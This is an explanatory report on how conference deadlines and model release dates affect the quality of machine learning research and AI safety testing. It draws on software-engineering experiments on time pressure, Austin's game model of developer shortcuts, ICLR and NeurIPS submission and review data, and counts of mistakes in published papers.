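# How deadline pressure changes the quality of machine learning research and safety evaluation

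## What is deadline pressure, and how might it lower quality?

Deadline pressure is the strain of having to finish work by a date that leaves too little time to do it well. In machine learning, where programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, it comes mainly from conference deadlines for submitting papers and from companies' planned release dates for AI models. Before a model is released, someone has to test it for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Psychologists and software engineers have measured the effects of haste in their own fields for decades. There are far fewer measurements for AI safety testing, where most of the evidence is testimony from the people involved.

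Conference deadlines are rigid. For example, *Call For Papers 2026* from NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, set 4 May for abstracts, 6 May for full papers with all supplementary material, and 24 September for decisions. An author who is not ready on 6 May has to wait for another conference. Thousands of others work towards the same deadline. The main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The schedule also limits reviewing. When some authors asked why they could not answer late objections, the chairs replied that allowing this fairly would add weeks to a schedule they could not extend.

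A release date is looser, since the company sets it and can move it. During training, developers periodically save versions of a model, called checkpoints, and testers often receive an earlier checkpoint than the public does. The testing window is the period between testers' first access to a model and the decision or release that their findings are meant to inform. Some testers work for the developer, while others work for external evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

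The quickest tests are automated benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that software runs and scores. The evaluation harness is the code that gives the model its tasks and tools and scores the results. A bug in it can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. Even with a sound harness, a model may not show everything it can do at the first attempt. Testers can bring out more with better prompts or tools, which is called elicitation. Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or software, for harmful behaviour or ways around a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red teams often look for inputs that trigger harmful behaviour.

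Two slower kinds of test involve more human judgement. In an uplift trial, experimenters compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without the model. An alignment audit is an open-ended investigation of whether a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend. The developer reports the model's capabilities, the safety tests and the release decision in a document called a system card. By then the model may already be in use inside the company, which is called internal deployment, so an undiscovered fault can do harm before any public release.

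### Scarce time, and what resembles it

Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2020), in *What do we know about time pressure in software development?*, define time pressure as the perception that time is scarce relative to the demands of the task. By this definition, a tester whose manager wants a month's work "soon" is under time pressure even without a formal deadline, while a tester with ten days to do three days' work is not. Other researchers measure time pressure across a whole project. One formula, reported in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), subtracts the time the customer allowed from the time the project should need, then divides the result by the time it should need. A project that should take ten weeks but is allowed only six has a time pressure of 40%.

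Long hours often accompany time pressure but are distinct from it. People may work late because the task demands it, or because their managers see late nights as a sign of commitment, as in some of the companies that Kuutila and colleagues describe. Either way, they get tired, and tiredness causes mistakes of its own. Lack of staff can create time pressure, and chronic understaffing was its root cause in one product development project. But an extra month will not supply expertise that nobody on the team has, or computing power if the team lacks machines to run the tests on. Competition may set the date, and it may also lead a company to accept a risk it fully understands, which more testing time would do little to change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the extreme case a race to the bottom, in which rivals progressively cut precautions to gain an advantage.

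### How haste could do damage

Faster decisions tend to be less accurate, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. In 1911 the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer, and found that their accuracy varied systematically with the time they took. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews later work on humans, monkeys, ants and bumblebees. The dominant explanation is that a decision-maker collects evidence piece by piece and stops at some threshold of confidence. For example, an inspector deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of goods will examine fewer items if the threshold is lower, so the verdict will come sooner but be wrong more often.

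If each piece of evidence independently points the right way 75% of the time, a majority of three pieces is right 84% of the time and a majority of five 90%. Most of the gain comes from the early pieces, which is one reason to expect mild haste to lower quality a little and severe haste to lower it a good deal. Animals show the basic pattern too. In the experiment behind *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus*, 32 rats judged from flashes of light which of two ports held a reward, and over more than 514,000 trials most of them did better when they waited longer. For a model evaluation, the counterpart of another flash would be another run of the same test, though this is an inference from decisions that take a second to work that takes weeks.

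Hurried people can also skip work whose absence nobody notices. Kuutila and colleagues cite interviews in which hurried developers start to omit code reviews, tests of individual components and documentation, and a customer doesn't see these omissions at delivery. A programmer quoted in StickyMinds' *Will tighter deadlines improve software quality* had never known anyone to get a bad review for sloppy software, though people did get criticised for spending too long on tests. Skipped work can be hard to see in research papers too. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility but only encourages them to upload their code, so a reader often cannot tell whether anyone reran an experiment that came out well the first time.

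Deadline pressure may also narrow what safety tests cover. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of how people test large language models, finds that red-teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about, or that have caused public controversy. The study does not concern deadlines, but when time runs short, other risks seem easiest to skip because no one is waiting for the results.

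Searching for faults differs from answering a single question because the search has no natural end. An engineer who finds one bug that explains a strange score may stop there and miss a second. A red-teamer who has found a few ways past a safeguard has something to report, even if worse ones exist. Time pressure makes the first acceptable answer more attractive. Kuutila and colleagues describe an example of stopping early, from a 19-month study of an internet start-up whose managers had created an artificial sense of emergency. Its decision-makers eventually ignored valid objections because they had come to value fast decisions over good ones. The firm went bankrupt, though one company's history cannot show that haste was to blame.

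Finally, people may know that their work is unfinished and submit it anyway. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher with long experience of organising the field's conferences, wrote that his group faced a deadline roughly every two months. Students sometimes came to him two months before one to ask for an idea they could complete in time. Researchers can send a rejected paper to the next conference and get new reviewers, so they lose little by submitting too early. Bengio believed that the system encouraged "half-baked work" that authors often never repaired after acceptance. His account draws on his experience and contains no measurements, and he blamed competition and the sheer number of papers as well as the deadlines.

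### Austin's model of shortcuts

Deadline pressure can lead even people who care about quality to cut corners knowingly. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes a case from Robert Austin of Harvard Business School, in which developers fell behind while installing software in a new factory. They took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, at a time when their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed some months later, as they had expected, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

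*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) models this kind of choice as a game. Two developers, Ana and Ben, report to one manager and compete for her favour. Each receives a task with a deadline, which has probability *p* of being too short for good work. Neither knows whether the other's deadline is long enough. A developer with enough time does the job properly. A developer without enough time must either admit a delay and deliver good work late, or take a shortcut that the manager cannot detect.

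The outcome depends on three penalties. A developer who admits a delay while the other appears to be on time suffers a career penalty, *C*. Shortcuts lower quality and harm the company's reputation, so both developers suffer *Q*₁ if only one takes a shortcut and *Q*₂ if both do. The model assumes that *Q*₁ < *Q*₂ < *C*. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses the simple values *Q*₁ = 2, *Q*₂ = 3 and *C* = 4.

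Suppose Ana has an impossible deadline and trusts Ben to be honest about his. If she admits the delay, she looks bad only if Ben's deadline is feasible, which has probability 1 − *p*. Her expected penalty is therefore 4 × (1 − *p*). If she takes a shortcut, her penalty is 2 whether or not Ben's deadline is feasible.

| Chance that a deadline is impossible (*p*) | Expected penalty for admitting a delay | Penalty for a shortcut | Ana's better choice |
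|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 2 | shortcut |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2 | shortcut |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2 | admit the delay |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 | admit the delay |

The switch comes at *p* = 0.5, or in general at 1 − *Q*₁/*C*. Below that point, every impossible deadline produces a shortcut, so a manager who adds slack and lowers *p* from 0.4 to 0.2 halves the number of shortcuts but does not eliminate them. Above it, Austin predicts no shortcuts, because missing a deadline carries little stigma when everyone does it. Very aggressive deadlines should therefore protect quality. INFORMS reports that he advised keeping generous dates for planning and tight dates as targets that few developers regularly meet.

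The prediction depends heavily on trust. If Ana expects Ben to cut corners, she loses 4 + 2*p* by admitting a delay and only 2 + *p* by taking a shortcut, so she cuts corners too, however common impossible deadlines are. A situation where both cut corners is therefore stable even above the threshold, and the prediction holds only if both developers settle on honesty because it is better for both.

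Basten and colleagues tested this with students in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 48 students made the choice in the abstract for small sums of money. They took shortcuts on 75% of impossible deadlines when *p* was 0.4 and on 21% when it was 0.9. The direction matched Austin's prediction, but shortcuts were still common at 0.6 and 0.75. In the second, 124 students did small web programming tasks, and the share fell only from 58% to 40%. But more aggressive deadlines, meaning a higher *p*, are also impossible more often, so shortcuts across all assignments in the second experiment, including feasible ones, rose from 26% at 0.4 to 36% at 0.9.

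*A prisoner's dilemma when agreeing to a management schedule* (2019) also raises the practical objection that nobody has reasonable estimates of the penalties, so a manager cannot know where the threshold lies. And the model suits a release date, which a company can postpone, much better than a conference date, which an author cannot change. Its more durable lesson concerns *C*. When admitting a delay carries little penalty, the reason for the shortcut largely disappears, without anyone having to set impossible deadlines.

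### The case for deadlines

Work tends to expand to fill the time available, and people who know they have extra time may use it badly. Basten and colleagues note that developers can respond to slack by slowing down or by "gold plating", adding features that no one asked for. Agile projects run in short cycles, typically of 20 working days, and *Dynamics of Agile Software Development* treats the urgency of their regular delivery dates as the key to such projects. It also argues that results can suffer when a team is too inactive. A shortage of time can help people focus on what matters most. Kuutila and colleagues repeat the example of the Apollo 13 ground crew, who worked exceptionally well under extreme time pressure.

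A common way to reconcile these claims is the Yerkes-Dodson law, an inverted U in which pressure raises performance up to a point and lowers it beyond that. Another is to separate pressure that people feel as a challenge, such as the importance of finishing an urgent job, from pressure that only hinders them, such as an impossible schedule. Both ideas are plausible but a little too flexible, since an inverted U fits almost any result unless someone says in advance where the peak lies. Lohan, Acton and Conboy (2014) complained in *Decision-Making Quality in Software Development* that studies of time pressure often gave paradoxical results and that the field had no agreed theory of it. The kind of performance that improves also matters, because a team that finds more faults per hour but works far fewer hours may still miss the most important fault.

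### Why rushed and unrushed projects are hard to compare

Comparing the number of flaws in rushed and unhurried projects can be a badly misleading way to measure the effect of haste, because the two groups differ in more than time. For example, if haste adds 50% more flaws to any project, routine projects might have 4 flaws when unhurried and 6 when rushed, while important projects, which get the best staff, have 2 and 3. If 80% of rushed projects are important but only 20% of unhurried ones are, both groups average 3.6 flaws, and haste seems to have no effect. If the rushed projects had weaker staff instead, the same comparison would exaggerate the harm. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor, here importance or staffing, is associated with haste and also affects quality.

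Real data carry the same risk. Kuutila and colleagues found an analysis of 66 company projects in which greater budget pressure was correlated with fewer defects, but they pointed out that it did not control for confounding factors. Poor quality can also cause time pressure, because software full of defects gets stuck in testing and delays the project.

AI releases add their own complications. A model that a company rushes out to compete with a rival may also be its most capable model and have the largest safety team and the longest system card. A longer card may list more problems simply because more people looked for them.

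Psychologists face a smaller version of this problem in the laboratory. People who answer quickly and make many errors may be less able or just less cautious, and *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* warns that neither speed nor accuracy alone shows which. Experimenters can address this by controlling the time. In one experiment that Heitz describes, people did the same task under limits ranging from 200 to 700 milliseconds. Companies are unlikely to set release dates at random, so researchers who study real projects have to look for cases where something unrelated to the work changed how much time people had.

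## How much does time pressure raise error rates in software engineering?

There is no single figure for how much time pressure raises error rates in software engineering. In most experiments, people under time pressure get more done per hour but find fewer faults in total or write less correct code. In the two experiments with the most detailed results, the effect ranged from finding a third fewer faults than unhurried people to a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Both experiments measured how well people find faults in existing work, which is more like safety testing than programming is.

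### What the reviews found

Kuutila and colleagues carried out the largest review, screening 5,414 sources and keeping 102 papers. Only 12 of these were experiments. Another 12 analysed company data on many projects, 13 were surveys and 12 were case studies. The rest were mainly simulations, mixed studies and theory, including Austin's model of shortcuts.

Researchers measured time pressure in very different ways. In company projects, some compared the actual schedule with the one a cost model predicted, while others asked project leaders whether deadline pressure was above average. Experimenters created the pressure themselves by setting a time limit or rewarding people who finished sooner. So projects that two papers both call "high-pressure" may have little in common.

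Kuutila and colleagues then excluded questionnaires and counted the papers that measured outcomes and tested them statistically. Nine found lower quality under time pressure and three found higher quality. Seven found higher productivity, two found that it rose only up to a point, and two found that it fell.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look because they reflect only the direction of each result. One of the nine had a *p*-value of 0.4, meaning a difference at least that large would appear 40% of the time if pressure had no effect. Two of the three opposing results were weaker still, with *p* above 0.9, and the third was a simple correlation. One experiment is counted on both sides because its hurried students found slightly fewer faults but wrote marginally better tests. Kuutila and colleagues also warned that studies with null results may be less likely to be published.

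In *The Role of Time Pressure in Software Projects*, Basten (2017) reviewed 13 papers and found inconsistent results. Kuutila's team included 11 of those papers in its own review, so the two reviews are not independent.

### Faults per hour and faults in total

Distinguishing two measures of success resolves some of the inconsistency. Efficiency is the number of faults a tester finds per hour, and effectiveness is the share of all known faults the tester finds. Rushing can raise efficiency while lowering effectiveness.

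Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, cite a study by Kemerer and Paulk in which code reviewers who read fewer than 200 lines an hour caught 56% to 66% of the faults, while those who read more than 800 caught only 29% to 33%. Suppose a program has 1,600 lines and 30 faults. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour and catches 60% of the faults finds 18 in 8 hours, or 2.25 an hour. A reviewer who reads 800 lines an hour and catches 30% finds 9 in 2 hours, or 4.5 an hour. The faster reviewer finds twice as many faults an hour but misses 21 instead of 12, and someone deciding whether to release the program should care more about the missed faults.

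Mäntylä and Itkonen ran an experiment with 130 students on a software testing course. The students tested the same features of jEdit, a text editor in which the researchers had planted faults. One year, a class of 79 had two hours to do this. The next year, a class of 51 could take as long as they liked and reported spending an average of 9.87 hours.

In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) had 54 students read the written requirements for a cash machine or an online shop, list the faults they noticed, and design test cases from the same document. Most did this twice, once under time pressure and once without. The pressure came from a bonus rather than a time limit. The researchers multiplied the score of each student working under pressure by a factor that fell every minute, from 1.8 after 5 minutes to 0.2 after 85.

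| Task | Pressure | Average faults found | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a text editor (Mäntylä and Itkonen) | two-hour limit | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| | no limit | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Reviewing requirements (Mäntylä and colleagues) | bonus for speed | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| | no bonus for speed | 4.8 | 4.3 |

When testing the editor, hurried students found a third fewer faults (14% of all known faults instead of 21%). In the requirements review, they found only 9% fewer, and the difference was not statistically significant. Quality scores for the test cases were almost identical, at 23.6 with time pressure and 23.5 without, but hurried students earned 43% more points per hour.

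The null result shows that mild time pressure does not always do measurable harm, but it doesn't show that haste is harmless. Plausible effects on the number of faults found ranged from a moderate loss to a small gain, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. They did not record how serious each fault was, so hurried students may have missed more serious ones. The stakes were also low, because the whole exercise counted for only 3.6% of the course total.

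The requirements review also suggests why hurried people find fewer faults. Students who spent longer found more faults, but those who felt more rushed did not find fewer. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that pressure reduced the number of faults found only because people spent less time looking, not because they became worse at it. Kuutila and colleagues suspected the same was true of the software studies as a whole. If they are right, a calm tester and an anxious one would miss about as many faults if both had two hours.

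The figures per hour are also hard to interpret, because testers usually notice the obvious faults first. Someone working at a steady pace will therefore find more per hour in the first two hours than over ten. Some of the threefold gain in the editor experiment may come from this effect rather than from faster work. The two groups also came from different years, and the hurried students worked in a classroom with staff present, while the others worked on their own and reported their own hours.

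Experience may change the effect of time pressure, but the evidence conflicts. In the requirements review, students with industrial work experience found 4.8 faults under pressure and 4.2 without it, while students without such experience found 4.1 under pressure and 5.1 without it. The difference in how pressure affected the two groups was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Kuutila's team also reviewed an experiment by Ramanujan and colleagues on short maintenance tasks, which measured the time people took rather than the errors they made. Time pressure improved the performance of less knowledgeable participants by 16% and of more knowledgeable ones by only 6%.

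### Several hurried testers or one thorough tester

Mäntylä and Itkonen compared giving testing time to one person with splitting it among several, by combining the results of students who had worked separately. Five testers with two hours each found an average of 19.3 different faults, 71% more than the 11.3 that one tester with no time limit found in about the same total time. Two testers with two hours each found 12.1.

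The likely reason is that people notice different things. Many of the faults in the editor were reported by only one or two students, and a forty-first hurried tester would still have found about 0.3 new faults on average. If hurried testers had all found the same easy faults, five would have done little better than one. Mäntylä and Itkonen note, though, that different faults may be easy for different people.

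Splitting the work among several testers also produces repeated reports. About 69% of the five testers' findings were real faults if repeats are ignored, but 42% if each repeat counts as a wasted report. The figure for one tester with no time limit was 73%. The researchers combined this percentage and the share of known faults found into one score. Even with repeats counted as waste, five hurried testers scored higher than one tester with no time limit (38% to 32%), but ten hurried testers scored lower than two with no time limit (35% to 39%). The advantage of a larger group therefore depends on how much effort it takes to sort its reports.

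An older study suggests that dividing the same hours among more people may not be enough to find many more faults. Biffl and Halling, whose data Mäntylä and Itkonen discuss, studied people reading a requirements document with no time limit. Two readers had together found 16% of the faults after two hours each, while a single reader had found 18% after four hours. Three readers had found 22.5% after two hours each, compared with 21% for one reader after six. Mäntylä and Itkonen believe that a real deadline would have changed this result, but their own experiment could not test this because it did not include people who tested for two hours without feeling rushed.

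### What hurried testers check

Time pressure can also change the kind of test that people write. Testers tend to check that a program does what its specification describes, and less often try situations the specification omits. For example, if a specification requires a phone number field to accept digits, most testers will enter digits, but fewer will try the plus sign that begins an international number. This is a form of confirmation bias, the general tendency to look for confirming evidence.

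*Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combines an experiment in Oulu, Finland, with three replications. In Oulu, 43 master's students designed tests for a music application. About half had 30 minutes and the rest had 60. The researchers listed 18 possible tests of behaviour that the specification described and 50 of behaviour that it did not. They measured bias as the share of the 18 that a student wrote minus the share of the 50. A student who wrote 9 of the 18 and 5 of the 50 would score 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and an unbiased student would score 0.

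The Oulu students showed clear bias, but those with 30 minutes were no more biased than those with 60. When Salman and colleagues analysed all four experiments together, however, time pressure significantly increased the bias. Results differed between sites, and none of the site characteristics the researchers examined explained why. The effect therefore looks real but inconsistent, and a single experiment of this size could easily miss it. The bias was also measured in the tests people designed, and nobody ran the Oulu tests to see which faults they would have caught.

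Using a language model for software testing may not remove confirmation bias. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that ChatGPT-4.0, now an old model, also favoured tests that matched the specification. This evidence does not show whether the bias matters more under a deadline.

### Errors in new code

Time pressure may harm code writing more than it harms testing. Topi, Valacich and Hoffer (2005) asked students to write database queries with time limits of 4 to 21 minutes. Kuutila and colleagues reanalysed the reported averages and found that students with less time wrote significantly fewer correct queries on simple tasks. On complex tasks, the drop was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). Unlike the testers, these students did not produce more per minute when they had less time. An experiment by Jørgensen and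 Sjøberg, with only ten people, also found that programmers under time pressure spent less effort and made more errors.

Mäntylä and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of task. Testers try to find as many faults as possible, so their work can still be useful if they skim or skip parts. Someone writing a query needs one correct answer, and an incomplete query is worth little. The researchers therefore advise against putting time pressure on complex work that must be exactly right, such as programming an encryption algorithm.

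Studies of real projects also link time pressure to more errors, but less clearly. Kuutila and colleagues describe an analysis by Cataldo, who measured pressure by how tasks bunched together during distributed projects. The expected number of defects was 47.1% higher at the greatest pressure than at the least. In a project with 1,195 features, Cataldo and Herbsleb found that each extra week spent on a feature was associated with a 0.8% lower likelihood that it would fail when developers combined it with the rest.

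Hale and colleagues, however, did not find more defects in projects with expedited schedules. In Agrawal and Chari's data on projects in highly disciplined organisations, defects tended to increase under pressure, but the *p*-value was 0.4. None of these researchers assigned deadlines at random, so confounding may affect all their figures.

A case study at a telecommunications company suggests that time pressure causes some kinds of defects much more often than others. The study identified time pressure as the root cause of 40% of all defects. The share was 70% for algorithmic defects, where the code carried out a task incorrectly or inefficiently, but only 17% for functional defects, where a required feature was missing or wrong. These percentages come from one company and depend on people's judgements about causes after the event. But they are consistent with the experiment on database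 queries, since an algorithm, like a query, has to be exactly right.

Early gains in speed can disappear later. Most of the simulation models that Kuutila and colleagues examined assume that a compressed schedule raises a project's total effort, often because developers have to repair rushed work. A two-hour experiment is too short to measure this extra work. At another telecommunications company, tight budgets led at least 12 teams to repeat the same cheap patch instead of paying for one proper solution.

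### Is moderate pressure best?

*The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003) found no significant effect of schedule pressure on quality. As pressure rose, projects at first took less time and effort, and then more, which is the U-shaped curve the Yerkes-Dodson law would predict. Kuutila and colleagues gave this study less weight because it did not report its sample size.

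A later study reached a different result for deadlines. In *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, Nan and Harter (2009) analysed projects at a large technology firm (66, by Kuutila's count), accounting for differences in size, complexity, process and quality. They found the U-shape for budget pressure (too little money or paid effort for the work) but, contrary to their prediction, no significant curve for schedule pressure (too early a delivery date). Projects under more schedule pressure took less time and effort.

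Neither study found a U-shaped curve for errors, so neither supports the idea that moderate deadlines improve quality. The uncontrolled correlation mentioned earlier between budget pressure and fewer defects comes from the 2009 data, where schedule pressure correlated just as strongly with more defects.

### What teams stop doing

Laboratory participants have a fixed task, but a real team can respond to a deadline by changing what it checks. The makers of the Firefox web browser did this when they moved to rapid releases. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, drawing on an earlier case study by some of the same researchers, the project narrowed its regression testing, which checks that new code has not broken old features. It also hired contractors and relied less on its large community of volunteer testers. These changes in testing do not show whether users encountered more faults.

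Most of the other evidence is self-reported. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle, more than named any other obstacle. A study of 31 developers at four companies found that they avoided pair programming when a release was near because they expected to get more done alone. Testing is especially exposed to time pressure because it comes last, so testers lose time if design and programming overrun and the release date stays fixed.

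### Research code and evaluation harnesses

None of these experiments involved machine learning code, so applying their results to it is an inference. The inference is strongest for an evaluation harness, because a harness has to be exactly right, like a database query, and many of its possible bugs are algorithmic. Suppose a harness times out too early on 50 of 500 tasks and counts each as a failure. A model that would have solved 60% of the tasks, including 30 of those 50, scores 54%. The bug is easy to miss because nothing crashes and 54% is a plausible score. Bugs like this have affected published AI results.

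Faults of this kind are probably harder to find than those in the experiments. The students testing jEdit knew how a text editor should behave and could see on the screen when it did something strange, but nobody knows in advance what score a new model should get. Many harness bugs are omissions, such as a missing instruction to clear the files left by the previous task. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite an experiment in which people noticed an unnecessary line of code more than five times as often as a missing one.

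Confirmation bias could make bugs harder to catch under time pressure. A hurried researcher may test the evaluation harness with a correct answer, see that it earns a point, and move on, missing a bug that appears only when a model gives a correct answer in an unexpected format. If the resulting score matches what the team hoped for, they have little reason to check again.

The percentages from these experiments should not be applied to machine learning work. These studies lasted minutes or hours and mostly involved students, while a rushed launch can last weeks and exhaust experienced staff. The experiments also counted all faults equally, but a single scoring bug can change the result for every model a team tests, even if the team fixed many others.

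## Do conference deadlines make machine learning papers worse?

Conference deadlines may make machine learning papers worse, but no study has shown that they do. Researchers crowd work into the days before a deadline, and published papers contain more mistakes than they did a few years ago. But over the same period, submissions have multiplied, authors have started to write with AI, and reviewers have had more to read. Nobody has separated the effect of deadlines from the effects of these changes. The closest thing to a direct test compared two conferences with a journal that has no submission deadlines and found about as many mistakes in the journal's papers.

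The case against deadlines comes largely from Bengio, who wrote that researchers rushing to meet them produce many papers but do not have enough time to check things properly. Journals typically ask for repeated rounds of improvement, which conference papers rarely get, so errors that researchers could have caught with another month end up in print. Bengio estimated that PhD students were finishing with at least 50% more papers than 20 or 30 years earlier, and he thought that researchers would once have held many of these papers back. He was also convinced that some of the most important advances came from slower work, with time to step back and verify.

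If he is right, papers finished just before the deadline should be worse than papers finished early, and a journal that takes submissions all year should publish fewer errors than a conference. Researchers have collected data on both points, though rarely to study deadlines.

### Work bunches before deadlines

University of Edinburgh's *Conference submission times* plots when authors first submitted their papers to NeurIPS between 2003 and 2008, using receipts that some of them forwarded. Submissions climb steeply in the final hours before the deadline. The real rush was probably greater, because the plot doesn't show when authors replaced an early draft on the last night.

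Submission times are only a rough guide to when people worked, since someone can finish a paper in March and send it in May. Computing records are a better guide. *A Green(er) World for A.I* (Zhao, Frey and colleagues, 2023) compared the monthly power use of a research computing cluster at MIT with the number of conference deadlines in each month of 2020 and 2021. Power use rose sharply from about February 2021, ahead of a concentration of deadlines, and was well above its level a year earlier, although temperatures were similar. But in both years many deadlines fell in spring and summer, when cooling the machines takes more power. The cluster may also have had more users in the second year. Zhao and colleagues said they had not shown a definitive connection between deadlines and power use.

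The people who run such clusters plan for a rush before deadlines. Tübingen ML Cloud's *ML Cloud Conferences* lists about 20 conferences so the team can avoid regular maintenance near those deadlines. Technion, an Israeli university, tells its users not to wait until the last minute because jobs tend to flood the cluster then.

Reviewers also leave their work late. ICLR 2025 (the International Conference on Learning Representations) gave them 22 days, but 59.3% of on-time reviews arrived in the last three, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026). *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts submissions all year, gives each reviewer a separate due date. By a measure that allows for this difference, the busiest three days contained 35.4% of ICLR's reviews but only 6.8% of TMLR's. ICLR and TMLR also differ in other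 ways, so deadlines may not explain the whole gap.

Reviewers who submit close to the deadline also seem to take more shortcuts. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) estimates how much of the text in conference reviews came from a language model. For ICLR 2024, the estimate is 11.3% for reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline and 8.8% for earlier ones. Three other conferences show the same pattern, including one on robot learning, where the share rose from 3.9% to 7.3%. Deadlines may push reviewers to use AI, or reviewers who leave things late may be more likely to use it anyway.

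### Late papers do almost as well as early ones

The largest study of submission times found that early papers were accepted only slightly more often than late ones. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28,086 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. ICLR accepted 44.0% of papers submitted at least a week early and about 43% of last-minute ones. The correlation between submitting early and being accepted was between 0.05 and 0.06, which means that timing accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in acceptance.

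Even such a weak relationship is statistically significant in a sample this large. Jung and colleagues recommended submitting early to improve a paper's chances, but they acknowledged that their results were only correlations. Both acceptance rates are above the overall rate of 38.9%, so papers submitted between those times must have been accepted less often, which haste alone would not explain.

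Confounding could have pushed the result in either direction. Experienced groups may both plan ahead and write better papers, which would make lateness look more harmful than it is. Many early papers are also probably resubmissions, whose authors have had more time and a set of reviews to learn from. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) reports that papers already online for more than three months at the ICLR deadline got higher scores and were accepted more often in each of four years, but another conference had probably rejected many of them first.

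On the other hand, Jung and colleagues left out withdrawn papers. Authors often withdraw after bad reviews, so if late papers got more bad reviews, many of the worst would be missing from the data. The submission times may also be misleading. ICLR asks for an abstract about a week before the full paper, so an early timestamp may show when authors registered a paper rather than when they finished it.

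Even perfect timestamps would not measure time pressure, because a team that submits five minutes before the deadline might have worked on its paper for a year, and one that submits two days early might have started six weeks before and skipped half of its checks.

Last-minute papers did better in one field outside machine learning. arXiv, the website where physicists and computer scientists post papers before publication, has a daily cut-off for its next announcement. *Last but not Least* (2010) reports that in one branch of theoretical physics, papers submitted in the final 20 minutes before the cut-off tended to receive more citations than others that appeared in the same position in the announcement, but that this was not the case in a neighbouring branch. One suggested reason is that physicists with a competitive result rush to claim it first. If so, the rush is a sign of the paper's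 importance. Authors also have little reason to submit unfinished work, because missing the cut-off delays the announcement by only a day.

### Acceptance is a poor measure of quality

All the results for ICLR depend on reviewers' judgements, which are inconsistent. In 2021, NeurIPS picked 10% of its submissions at random and had two committees review each one independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). If each committee had accepted 22.7% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half (50.6%).

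Random disagreement among reviewers makes any effect of haste harder to see, but it cannot easily hide a large one. The two NeurIPS committees' average final scores had a correlation of 0.59. If each score reflects a paper's merit plus independent random error, one committee's score has a correlation with merit of the square root of 0.59, or 0.77. Jung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.077 between early submission and average score at ICLR. If ICLR reviewers are about as consistent as those at NeurIPS, dividing by 0.77 gives a correlation of 0.10 between early submission and merit, which is still weak.

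A more serious problem is that "merit" here means whatever reviewers tend to agree on, and they can agree on a paper without checking it. In the 2021 experiment, one committee accepted four papers that turned out to have fatal flaws, and chose one of them for special attention at the conference. Reviewers also consider whether an idea is new and interesting, which a rushed final month may not affect. Haste is more likely to cause wrong formulas and skipped checks, which reviewers may never notice.

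Later citations are not clearly a better measure of quality. NeurIPS ran a smaller version of the experiment in 2014, and *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) found no correlation between the scores of accepted papers and their later citations. Fashionable topics and famous authors also attract more citations. The 2021 paper offers some evidence about hurried or overdue reviewing too. Agreement between the two committees fell as late reviews came in, and late reviews were shorter and written with less confidence. But the estimates of agreement were very uncertain because the experiment covered only 166 papers.

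It is less clear whether reviewing has become worse as the field has grown. NeurIPS submissions increased more than fivefold between the two experiments, but the share of accepted papers that a second committee would have rejected barely changed from 49.5% in 2014. At ICLR, a statistical measure of agreement between reviewers did fall, from 56% in 2017 to 39% in 2020. Either way, weak reviewing is a rival explanation to deadline pressure for published errors, since a mistake is published only if both the authors and the reviewers miss it.

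### Mistakes in published papers

Counting mistakes avoids relying on reviewers' opinions. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR. The mistakes included wrong formulas, faulty calculations and contradictions between text and tables, but not poor writing or unoriginal ideas. One copy of the model searched each paper. A second copy rechecked every suspected mistake, discarded false alarms and marked the remaining mistakes that might change the results or seriously mislead a reader.

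To test the checker's accuracy, the researchers examined 316 suspected mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. To estimate how many mistakes it missed, they planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. If 83.2% of those were real and it found 60% of all real mistakes, the true average would be about 6.5 per paper. This is a rough estimate, because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

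Most of the mistakes were minor, such as a paper giving the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. But some were serious. In an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

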